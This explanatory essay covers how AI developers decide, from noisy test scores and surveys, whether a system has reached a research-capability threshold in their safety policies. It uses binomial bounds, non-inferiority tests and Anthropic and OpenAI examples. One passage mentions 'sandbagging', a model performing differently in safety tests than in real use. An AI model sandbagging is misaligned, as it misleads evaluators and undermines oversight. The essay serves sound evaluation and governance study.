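# How to decide from noisy evidence that an AI system has reached a given level of research capability

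## What is being decided, and why the scores leave room for doubt

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety policies that say how they must protect a system, or the public, once the system can do certain dangerous things. Most of the listed abilities concern weapons and hacking, but one concerns AI research, meaning how far a system can do, or speed up, the work of the people who build AI systems. If AI systems carry out a large share of the research behind their successors, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can test or prepare for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that faster AI research could very quickly bring on every other listed threat.

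A policy of this kind describes one or more capability levels, which the companies usually call "capability thresholds". A capability level is a stated degree of ability to do AI research, such as being able to replace an entry-level researcher. Someone eventually has to decide whether a given system has reached that level. That yes or no, together with the consequences the policy attaches to it, is a declaration. A declaration can be wrong because it relies on messy evidence, such as scores on small sets of test tasks, surveys of staff who work with the system, and trends across successive models. A false alarm is declaring a level reached when it has not been, and a miss is not declaring it when it has.

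OpenAI's 2026 assessment of its Astra model is an example from cybersecurity rather than research. In August, the company said only that it could not rule out the Critical level of capability. That was a precaution, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. After more tests, the company wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that it now believed Astra met the level, which obliges it to apply stronger safeguards.

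### The levels in force

Anthropic's current wording dates from version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026. It may change, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering an update. A system can reach the level by either of two routes.

The first is substitution. Anthropic would count the level as reached if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A system would fall short of this demanding standard if it could do nearly all of the research but needed people for the rest, or if it could do everything but at ten times the cost of the staff.

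The other route concerns the speed of progress across models. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities in aggregate improve. It compares that rate with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

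Anthropic defines "doubling" as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, and this kind of progress compounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a baseline year, the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a year at double the rate means roughly 81-fold growth rather than 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive is not enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the output.

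Anthropic has written several versions of this text. The February 2026 version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean either faster progress overall or more productive researchers. In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it settled on faster progress overall in the April version. In the July version, it addressed a harder case, in which progress is steady or even slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. The level would not count as reached in that case, because other things that slow progress might continue to offset the help from AI. Anthropic concedes in the log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

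Under the second route, a company's overall course of development can reach the level even if no single model does. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. The upper level, Critical, means fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator, which would come before research accelerates, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator, visible only once the acceleration is under way,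 is an improvement the size of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks.

These definitions come from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but two weeks later it was still judging Astra under the framework.

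Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had much the same structure in 2025. It set one level for AI assistance that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for a system that can fully automate the work of any team of Google's AI researchers at roughly comparable cost.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe in some detail what a system must be able to do, but neither gives a number for how sure the company must be that the system can do it. Anthropic's wording gives some hints. The company may count a doubling that it observes or one that it only expects, and automation's role in that doubling need only be plausible, which is a weak requirement. Two careful people could read the same sentence, look at the same evidence and give opposite answers because one wants proof and the other wants a good chance.

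### Who declares, and what follows

Both companies judge their own systems. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, drafted by internal experts, which must discuss whether the company has crossed the relevant thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can ask for an outside review. The board and the Trust must also approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose the risk anyway.

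OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached a given level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has reached the level, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation by human experts or outside testers. OpenAI says that the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", not the scores alone. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

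The consequences of declaring that a system has reached a capability level vary a good deal. When a model reaches the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires security controls that meet the standard for that level. The consequence at the Critical level is, on paper, about as heavy as a company can impose on itself, because OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

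Anthropic's list is longer and less firm. The company plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. It intends to check systematically how its models tend to behave, and to run internal attack testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than its bug bounty participants do. Anthropic separates these plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has such a system, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has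 not yet matched them.

The first version of the policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. GovAI also notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. So the way a company words and judges its own levels can affect people who never agreed to the policy.

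A declaration at Anthropic also changes who can see the evidence. If a Risk Report covers a model that the company judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold, and the public version omits information an outside safety researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. Failing to recognize that a model has crossed the threshold would therefore delay precautions, and could also keep the evidence from the outsiders best placed to notice the mistake.

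### Eleven tasks out of twenty

In an invented example, a developer tests an AI system on 20 research tasks, each of which the system either solves or does not. The tasks are independent, so for a system with a given overall success rate, solving one task doesn't change its chance of solving the next. The developer has set the line for reaching the capability level at a true success rate of 60%. The system solves 11 tasks, or 55%.

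The true success rate is the share of tasks the system would solve if the supply of such tasks were endless. It can't be observed directly, and the score on a sample of 20 tasks varies by chance. A score of 11, for example, would be unsurprising from a system exactly on the 60% line or from one clearly below it. A system with a true rate of 60% would solve 11 or fewer of the 20 tasks about 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would solve 11 or more about 41% of the time.

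The standard error, the usual measure of how much a score varies by chance, is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20) here, or about 11 percentage points. The score is 5 points from the threshold, less than half the standard error.

A confidence bound turns the wobble into a limit on what the true rate could reasonably be. To find the lower bound, imagine ever weaker systems and ask at which true rate a score of 11 or better would become a one-in-twenty fluke. For the upper bound, imagine ever stronger systems and ask when a score of 11 or worse would become equally rare. If the true rate is p, the chance of solving exactly k tasks is C(20,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20,k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks from 20. Adding up the relevant chances and solving for p gives:

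- lower bound: the chance of 11 or more equals 5% when p = 34.7%
- upper bound: the chance of 11 or fewer equals 5% when p = 74.1%

These are one-sided 95% bounds, about 35% and 74%. Each allows a 5% risk of error on its own side, so the range between them is a 90% interval. Statisticians call such bounds exact because they are calculated directly from the binomial formula above rather than from a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for so few tasks.

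The 60% line lies well between the bounds, so at this level of confidence, the 11 solved tasks do not show whether the system has reached it.

The "95%" describes the method. Someone who computes lower bounds this way for many systems will set the bound above the true rate at most 5% of the time. The figure is not the probability that this particular system's true rate is above 35%. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about how likely different true rates were before the test.

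A prior describes how likely each possible true rate seemed before the test. Combining it with the result gives the posterior, which describes how likely each rate seems afterwards. An evaluator who starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then sees the system solve 11 of 20 tasks, should put the probability that the true rate is 60% or more at about 31%. Another evaluator remembers that the previous model solved 8 of 20 such tasks and gives that result as much weight as the new one, which lowers the probability to only about 5%. A third might object that new models nearly always beat old ones, start from a more optimistic prior and finish well above 31%. All three have the same data, and none has made an arithmetic mistake. A posterior tells people what they want to know, which is how likely it is that the system has reached the line, but somebody has to defend the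 choice of prior.

### From the score to the harm

The example so far concerns only the gap between the score and the system's true success rate on tasks like those in the suite. More data can narrow that gap, but it takes a lot. With 110 solved out of 200, the bounds would be about 49% and 61%, and the 60% line would still lie between them. If the system went on solving 55%, the developer would need about 280 tasks before the upper bound fell below 60%. That many short quizzes would be easy to produce, but when each task represents days of expert work, and somebody has to write it and check the solution, it is a large expense to resolve a difference of five percentage points.

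The test suite may also be a poor measure of the capability. The developer picked the tasks and the threshold, such as solving 60% of them, because they seemed to go together with something like the ability to replace a researcher, but the score may overstate or understate that ability. A system may do well on self-contained tasks with clear marking and still struggle in a real project, where much of the difficulty is working out what to try. Tests can understate what a system can do because people keep finding better tools and prompts for existing models, so OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It also names the possibility of "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than it would under real conditions.

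More tasks of the same kind would not help with any of this. If the system solved 1,100 of 2,000 tasks, the developer would know its true success rate to within about two percentage points, but would know no more than before about whether 60% was the right threshold. Statistics could help somewhat if someone collected different data, such as whether past models' scores on the suite predicted how much they sped up research. But the number of past models is limited, and the research changes along with them.

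Anthropic ran into this problem with an older level, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, which its current policy no longer lists. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, and wrote in the same announcement that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Test suites provide even less direct evidence about the doubling route, which requires comparing actual progress with the progress that would have occurred without significant help from AI. Nobody can directly measure the latter in a period when AI was helping.

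The widest gap is between having the capability and causing harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Whether a system that can do AI research leads to such harm depends on who can use it, how well the company guards it, how it tends to behave when unobserved, and what other developers have already released. There is no long record of such disasters from which to estimate a rate, so statistics are of little use here except for measuring how well particular safeguards hold up. The rest of the judgment rests on arguments about how events might unfold, and companies sometimes change their minds about those arguments. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter protection, because it had concluded that the level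 of ability it first specified did not require it.

For the same reason, a declaration can be correct while the danger is small. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the company's "early warning threshold". If they had, declaring in July that the level had been reached would not have been a false alarm, even if no harm followed.

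## Declaring when the best estimate reaches the line

The best-estimate rule is the simplest way to decide. A developer declares a capability level reached when the measured score is at or above the line, however uncertain that score is. In the invented example, with 20 research tasks and a line of 60%, a system must solve at least 12 tasks. The system solved 11, so the developer would not declare the level reached.

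### The case for ignoring the error bars

Leaving out the uncertainty has advantages when a company judges its own products. The developer can write the rule down in one sentence before anyone tests the model, and anyone who knows the score and the pass mark can work out the verdict, including people who don't trust the company. If the system solves 13 tasks, a developer eager to release it can't call the result inconclusive because the error bars are wide, and neither can a critic if it solves 11.

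The rule also requires fewer choices. A confidence bound depends on the confidence level, for which 95% is only a convention, and a posterior depends on the prior. Under the best-estimate rule, people can still argue about the tasks and the line, but they can do so before the result comes in.

The rule is designed to favour neither kind of error. On average, the share of tasks a system solves in a random sample equals the share it would solve across all the tasks. Running fewer tasks makes the verdict noisier but doesn't guarantee a "no". If the rule instead required 95% confidence that the system was above the line, a developer that ran only five tasks would never have to declare anything, even if the system solved all five.

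An evaluator who started out treating every true rate as equally likely, and then saw the system solve exactly 12 tasks, would put the probability that it has reached the line at about 48%. Declaring at nearly even odds is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad, but it is harder to defend if one is ten times as bad as the other.

### How often the verdict is wrong

The binomial formula gives the chance of a declaration for any true success rate. The table compares pass marks of 12 out of 20 and 120 out of 200, both of which put the line at 60%.

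| True success rate | Chance of a declaration, 20 tasks | Chance of a declaration, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 55% | 41% | 9% |
| 60% | 60% | 53% |
| 65% | 76% | 94% |
| 70% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With 20 tasks, the developer would raise a false alarm about 13% of the time for a system truly at 45%, and would miss a system truly at 75% about 4% of the time. Many people would accept those error rates for such a small test. The rule does much worse close to the line, where a system truly at 59% would set off a false alarm about 56% of the time. Running 200 tasks almost eliminates the errors for systems far from the line, but hardly helps for a system right at the line.

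Engineers who approve manufacturing processes have the same problem. A factory may accept a supplier's process if an index called C_pk is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average part to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations, so a high value means that few parts are out of tolerance. Engineers typically estimate it from about 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, worked out how often a process passes. In large samples, the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the true value, and the chance of approval is roughly

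Φ(√n × (C − C₀) / σ)

Here n is the number of parts, C is the true index, C₀ is the threshold, σ measures how much the estimate varies, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the true index equals the threshold, C − C₀ is zero, so the expression in brackets is zero for any n. Half of the bell curve lies below zero, so the chance of approval is one half. Adding parts narrows the distribution of estimates, but it stays centred on the threshold.

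At the usual threshold, Jiang and Yang put σ at about 1.05. With 30 parts, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a process that exactly meets the standard could easily measure 1.15 or 1.5. Their proof doesn't cover some special cases, such as a perfectly centred process, but the main argument also applies to test scores, because the share of solved tasks follows a bell curve when there are many tasks. In the 20-task example, a system exactly at the line has a 60% chance of passing rather than 50%, because a score of exactly 12 counts as a pass and comes up 18% of the time.

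More data narrows the range of systems for which the verdict is unreliable. With 20 tasks, the chance of a declaration is between 25% and 75% for systems with true rates from about 50% to 65%. With 200 tasks, that range shrinks to about 57% to 62%. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the width takes four times as many tasks.

When a system is very close to the line, this rule is little better than a coin toss, but that isn't always a serious fault. A system that can solve 59% of research tasks is hardly less dangerous than one that can solve 61%, so confusing the two may do little harm. The mistake matters more if a company has promised to do something drastic, such as halt development, once a system reaches the line, and nothing before then.

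### What Anthropic did with its pass marks

Anthropic used pass marks for its older capability level, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes two internal suites of research tasks. In the first, a model has to improve machine-learning code or train small models, and its result is often compared with a human expert's solution.

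| Task in the first suite | Pass mark | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 4 to 100 times faster, depending on the variant | 73 times faster in the best run; passed two variants but not the hard one |
| Forecast a time series | Match an expert's solution | Passed the easy and medium variants but not the hard one |
| Build software around a weaker model to improve its results on a text-based task | Above 0.9 | 0.625 at best |
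| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster on average | 3 times faster |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 1, on a scale set by experts | 1.25 in one run, generally well below 1 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 64% of the basic cases |

Opus 4 passed some of these marks and failed others, and the best-estimate rule doesn't cover mixed results. For a set of four biology tests in the same document, Anthropic specified that a model had to match humans on all of them. It didn't specify how many of the six research tasks a model had to pass. It concluded that Opus 4 was well below the marks on most of the evaluations, which is a reasonable reading of the table but relies on judgment rather than a fixed rule.

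Whether Opus 4 passed the robot task depends on what counts as the measured value, because its best run passed but its typical run did not. Anthropic also tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training and gave its decision-makers the highest score. For Sonnet 4, an earlier snapshot scored right at the robot mark, while the released version scored no higher than 0.35. Taking the highest score is cautious, but it gives up the evenness of the best-estimate rule. If three snapshots all had a true success rate of 45% and each was tested on 20 tasks, the chance that at least one would pass 12 or more is about 34%, compared with 13% for a single snapshot.

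The second suite consists of self-contained research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic set a threshold of 0.6 for the weighted average of the results. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that the older model may have scored higher partly because the company had tuned the prompts and settings for it. If so, part of the score reflected the test's set-up rather than the models' ability.

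Both new models did pass the mark on a separate test, which Anthropic used for a lower checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, and the mark was success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Both count as passes under the best-estimate rule, but the evidence for Opus 4 is much stronger. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would match or beat Opus 4's result about 3% of the time and Sonnet 4's about 21% of the time.

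Anthropic responded that the duplicate-removal test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows that any of them lacks the ability in question.

Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model had "roughly reached" the marks on the research suites that the company had set for easily ruling out the capability level. Anthropic didn't declare the level reached, arguing that replacing a junior researcher requires more than solving most of the short tasks such a person can solve. In its view, Opus 4.5 would struggle to stay on track for several weeks, investigate problems as a junior researcher would, and work well with colleagues. None of the 18 heavy users it surveyed thought the model could fully do the job. Anthropic added that the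 model had only just reached the marks, but a best-estimate rule requires no more than that.

The argument about long projects is plausible, since the suites contained no tasks that lasted weeks. It also means the marks were a proxy for an ability the tests didn't measure.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August 2026 the company's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. Anthropic still concluded that the research ability of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, remained well below that of its human researchers and engineers. METR, an outside reviewer, had examined an earlier conclusion of this kind. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion on automated research.

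Tests outside the companies also saturate, sometimes suddenly. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* measures whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published papers from their code. The team declared it solved after Opus 4.5 did far better in different software than in the team's own set-up. Correcting some grading errors by hand raised the score further. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on the software around it and how carefully somebody checked the answers.

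### CoBench and the 85% mark

Anthropic introduced a harder test, CoBench, in its August 2026 Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as a collection of problems from inside Anthropic that people had already solved. A model taking the test has to find the root cause of each problem. Anthropic removed the problems that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, could reliably diagnose. The company takes a score of 85% to mean that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

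An internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Under the best-estimate rule, the answer is therefore "no" for all three. Mowshowitz doesn't give the number of problems, a margin of error or the reasoning behind the 85%, but sampling noise is unlikely to change the verdict. Even if CoBench had only 50 problems, a model truly at 85% would almost never score as low as 63%. But with 100 problems, each score would have a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily explain the 4.5-point gap between the two Mythos models.

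The meaning of the 85% pass mark is less certain than the scores, because it depends on which problems are in the test. Anthropic removed problems that an earlier model could handle, so 62.8% is a share of the harder problems that remained, and Model 2 could presumably diagnose a larger share of the full set. Filtering keeps a test useful for longer, but if the company filtered again using Model 2, scores would fall and 85% would represent a higher level of ability than before. A developer that wants to fix its rule in advance would have to fix the set of problems too.

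Diagnosing known problems is also only part of research. A full substitute for the staff would have to notice problems and decide which are worth solving, which someone had already done in each of these cases. Other measures can give a different impression of the same model. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress. He suspects this understates Model 2's capability, since Anthropic may have built the model for internal research rather than for general skills.

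### When a pass leads to no declaration

If a developer sets a test mark for a capability level, and then denies that a model has reached the level when it meets the mark, critics can fairly ask what the mark was for. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He is writing about the thresholds in safety policies, but test marks are at least as easy to explain away. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

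Anthropic can reply that it never promised to declare the level reached when a model passed the 0.6 mark. When it set the mark in May 2025, it wrote that lower scores would rule the level out and that higher ones "would require closer scrutiny". None of its models had come close by then, so the company didn't invent this explanation to excuse Opus 4.5. The reasoning is also sound, because a model has to be able to do most of the short tasks to replace a researcher, but it could do them and still lack something else the job requires.

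But if the marks were only a warning sign, Anthropic wasn't using the best-estimate rule. A low score could produce a "no", but no score on either suite could produce a "yes", because a high score left the decision to people's judgement. The advantages of a rule fixed in advance and hard to argue with therefore applied only to models that scored below the marks. Once Opus 4.5 reached them, the verdict depended on how well it would cope with weeks of work in a team, and Anthropic had set no pass mark for that.

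In this case, the lack of a declaration made less difference than it might have. A declaration would have required a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.5 already met, and an argument that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic committed to publishing such an argument for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it had reached the level, and said this would avoid difficult judgments about borderline cases. That approach works when a precaution is easy enough to take every time. It wouldn't work for OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a halt to development.

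CoBench's 85% mark is closer to what the best-estimate rule needs, because it is meant to represent the level itself rather than a point below which the company needn't worry. It would become a rule if Anthropic committed in advance to declaring the level reached at 85% on a fixed set of problems.

A developer that isn't willing to promise so much based on one score could set two marks and use judgement only for scores between them. With 20 tasks and a line of 60%, for example, it could declare the level reached if the system solves 16 or more and rule it out if the system solves 8 or fewer. A system whose true success rate is exactly 60% would reach the upper mark about 5% of the time and fall to the lower one about 6% of the time, so people would still have to decide in the other 89% of cases.

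## Declaring only what the data demonstrate, including equality with experts

A stricter developer would declare a capability level reached only if the lower confidence bound is at or above the line. Under this lower-bound rule, anyone who claims that a system has an ability must provide enough evidence to make luck an unlikely explanation. The system that solved 11 of 20 tasks has a lower bound of about 35%, far below the 60% line, so the developer would declare nothing.

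The system would have to solve 17 tasks, whereas 12 are enough under the best-estimate rule. A system with a true success rate of 60% would solve 16 or more tasks 5.1% of the time, just over the permitted 5%, and 17 or more 1.6% of the time.

### The burden of proof

Claims that AI can do research affect investment, hiring and laws, and the people making these claims often stand to gain, so it seems fair to ask them for proof. In the US, drug companies must likewise show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) recommends cautious statistics because a mistake could lead the agency to accept a useless drug as effective.

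The lower-bound rule also guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when a system's true success rate is below the line, however close it is. With 20 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 59% would trigger a false alarm less than 2% of the time, compared with 56% under the best-estimate rule.

This rule also misses more systems that have reached the level. A system truly at 70% would solve 17 or more of the 20 tasks only 11% of the time, and even a system truly at 80% would do so only 41% of the time. A developer that wants to make the claim therefore has a good reason to run a larger test. With 200 tasks, the pass mark falls to 66% (132 tasks), and a system truly at 70% would pass about 90% of the time.

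### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

Some capability levels are defined by comparison with people rather than by a fixed success rate. Anthropic's substitution route, for example, depends on whether models could replace the company's research staff. An obvious test is to give experts and the system similar tasks and compare their results, but the comparison is easy to misread.

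Suppose experts solve 12 of 20 tasks and the system solves 6 of 20. A standard significance test calculates the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the two were equally good. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 11%. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this probability is below 5%, so the developer could report "no significant difference from experts" even though the system solved half as many tasks.

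The result shows only that the test was too small to settle the matter. An even smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference. If the system and the experts each attempted five tasks, a system that solved none would not differ significantly from experts who solved three.

Medical researchers often claim that treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence, and found this mistake in 67% of them. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin chosen in advance. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) warn that people may make the same mistake in machine learning, concluding that a medical model works equally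 well for two groups of patients because they found no significant difference.

### Testing for "not much worse"

No finite test can prove that two success rates are exactly equal. A developer can instead state a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as matching experts, and try to show that the system's shortfall is no larger than that.

Let C be the experts' true success rate, T the system's, and M the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the system is too far behind, and the data have to overturn it:

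- null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
- claim to demonstrate: C − T < M

The developer calculates an upper confidence bound for the shortfall, C − T, and the system passes if the bound is below M. This applies the lower-bound rule to a comparison, because an upper bound on how far the system trails the experts is also a lower bound on its performance relative to them. Under this rule, a noisy test makes passing harder because it widens the interval and raises the bound.

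An equivalence test has a margin on both sides, so the system must be neither much worse nor much better than the researchers it is compared with. That would be the wrong requirement for most capability levels, since a system that is better than researchers can still replace them. But an equivalence test would suit a developer that wants to replace an old test suite with a new one and needs to show that scores on the two are interchangeable.

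The usual method comes from *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987). Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, wanted to know whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount of it into the blood. His procedure uses one test to show that the difference is above the lower margin and another to show that it is below the upper margin. The versions count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins.

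Schuirmann compared this with an older method, in which researchers looked for a significant difference and, if they found none, checked that their study had probably been sensitive enough to find one. In his example, the margins are 20 units either way and the study has about 12 volunteers. If the measured difference is 10 units with a standard error of 6, researchers using the older method declare the drugs equivalent. If the standard error is only 2, they don't, because the same 10-unit difference is now statistically significant.

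That is backwards, and the two one-sided tests correct it. In the noisy study, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to 21 units, which goes past the margin, so the drugs fail. In the precise study it runs from about 6 to 14, so they pass. The drugs do differ, but by less than the amount that experts in the field had decided would matter. Schuirmann insisted that those experts, not the statistician, should set the margins.

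### Three hundred tasks per side

To see how much evidence a claim of equality needs, suppose that experts and the system each solve 60% of research tasks, and that the margin is 10 percentage points. The developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a system that is 10 points worse than the experts, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of passing one that matches them.

Each side's result varies by chance, so the variances add up. For n tasks per side, the variance of the difference is (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n = 0.48 / n. The margin has to be wide enough to cover both the 5% error, which takes 1.645 standard errors, and the 80% power, which takes another 0.842. This gives:

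n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.48 / 0.10² ≈ 297

The developer therefore needs about 300 tasks for the system and another 300 for the experts. Small changes to the assumptions can alter that number a lot.

| Change to the example | Tasks needed per side |
|---|---|
| None | about 300 |
| Error rate of 2.5% instead of 5% | about 380 |
| Equivalence in both directions | about 410 |
| Margin of 5 points instead of 10 | about 1,190 |
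| System truly 5 points worse than experts | about 1,210 |
| System truly 5 points better than experts | about 130 |

The FDA typically uses this 2.5% error rate. The last two rows show why demonstrating that a system is good enough is so hard when the system is slightly inferior, and much easier when it is better.

These figures assume independent tasks. Three hundred questions about the same piece of software would provide less information, because a system that misunderstands the software may fail many of them at once. But if experts and the system attempt the same tasks, some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, about 150 shared tasks would be enough.

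With 20 tasks per side, the developer could establish much less. If the experts and the system each solved 12, the upper bound on the system's shortfall would be about 25 points, so the developer could say that the system was probably not 30 points worse but couldn't rule out 20. To pass a test that allows a shortfall of up to 10 points, the system would have to solve at least 15 tasks if the experts solved 12. A system that was truly as good as the experts would pass only about 16% of the time.

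To get 80% power with only 20 tasks each, the developer would have to widen the margin to about 39 points. A system that solved 22% of the tasks would then count as matching experts who solved 60%. Showing equivalence within 10 points at success rates near 60% would require at least about 130 tasks per side, because with fewer the 90% interval would be too wide to fit between the margins.

A large sample can also be too small for the comparison that matters. Watson and colleagues considered a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will come back, with data on 4,230 patients in two groups. That was plenty to show that the model caught future recurrences at nearly the same rate in both groups. But because misses were rare, the researchers had essentially no chance of showing that the ratio of the two groups' miss rates was close to one. A developer comparing rare failures in AI research,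 such as serious errors that nobody notices, might have the same difficulty.

### Where the margin comes from

Whether a 10-point margin is small depends on how much experts add. The FDA handles this problem for drugs by defining two margins. The first is the full benefit that the established drug is known to provide over a placebo, estimated cautiously from past trials. If a new drug could be worse than the established one by that much, it might be no better than a placebo. The second is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed the first.

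One of the agency's examples is reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Past trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug must keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the agency approved reteplase. In antibiotic trials, where the benefit over no treatment is large, margins of 10 to 15 points are common.

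For AI research, the counterpart of a placebo might be people without research training, or an older model that everyone agrees cannot do the work. Suppose experts solve 60% of tasks, untrained people solve 45%, and the lower bound on this gap is 10 points. With a 10-point margin, a system could then pass while doing no better than the untrained group. Preserving half of that lower bound would require a 5-point margin, and therefore almost 1,200 tasks per side. If untrained people solved only 10%, a 10-point margin would be much easier to defend.

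The choice of margin also depends on practical considerations. The FDA may accept a wider margin if a new drug is safer or has some other important advantage. The same could apply to an AI system that is much faster or cheaper than researchers, since a company might use it in their place even if its work were slightly worse. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests that if a field treats a difference as noteworthy when one treatment wins, a researcher who wants to show equality shouldn't treat the same difference as trivial. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises a 5-point improvement on a benchmark can't easily dismiss a 5-point shortfall against experts.

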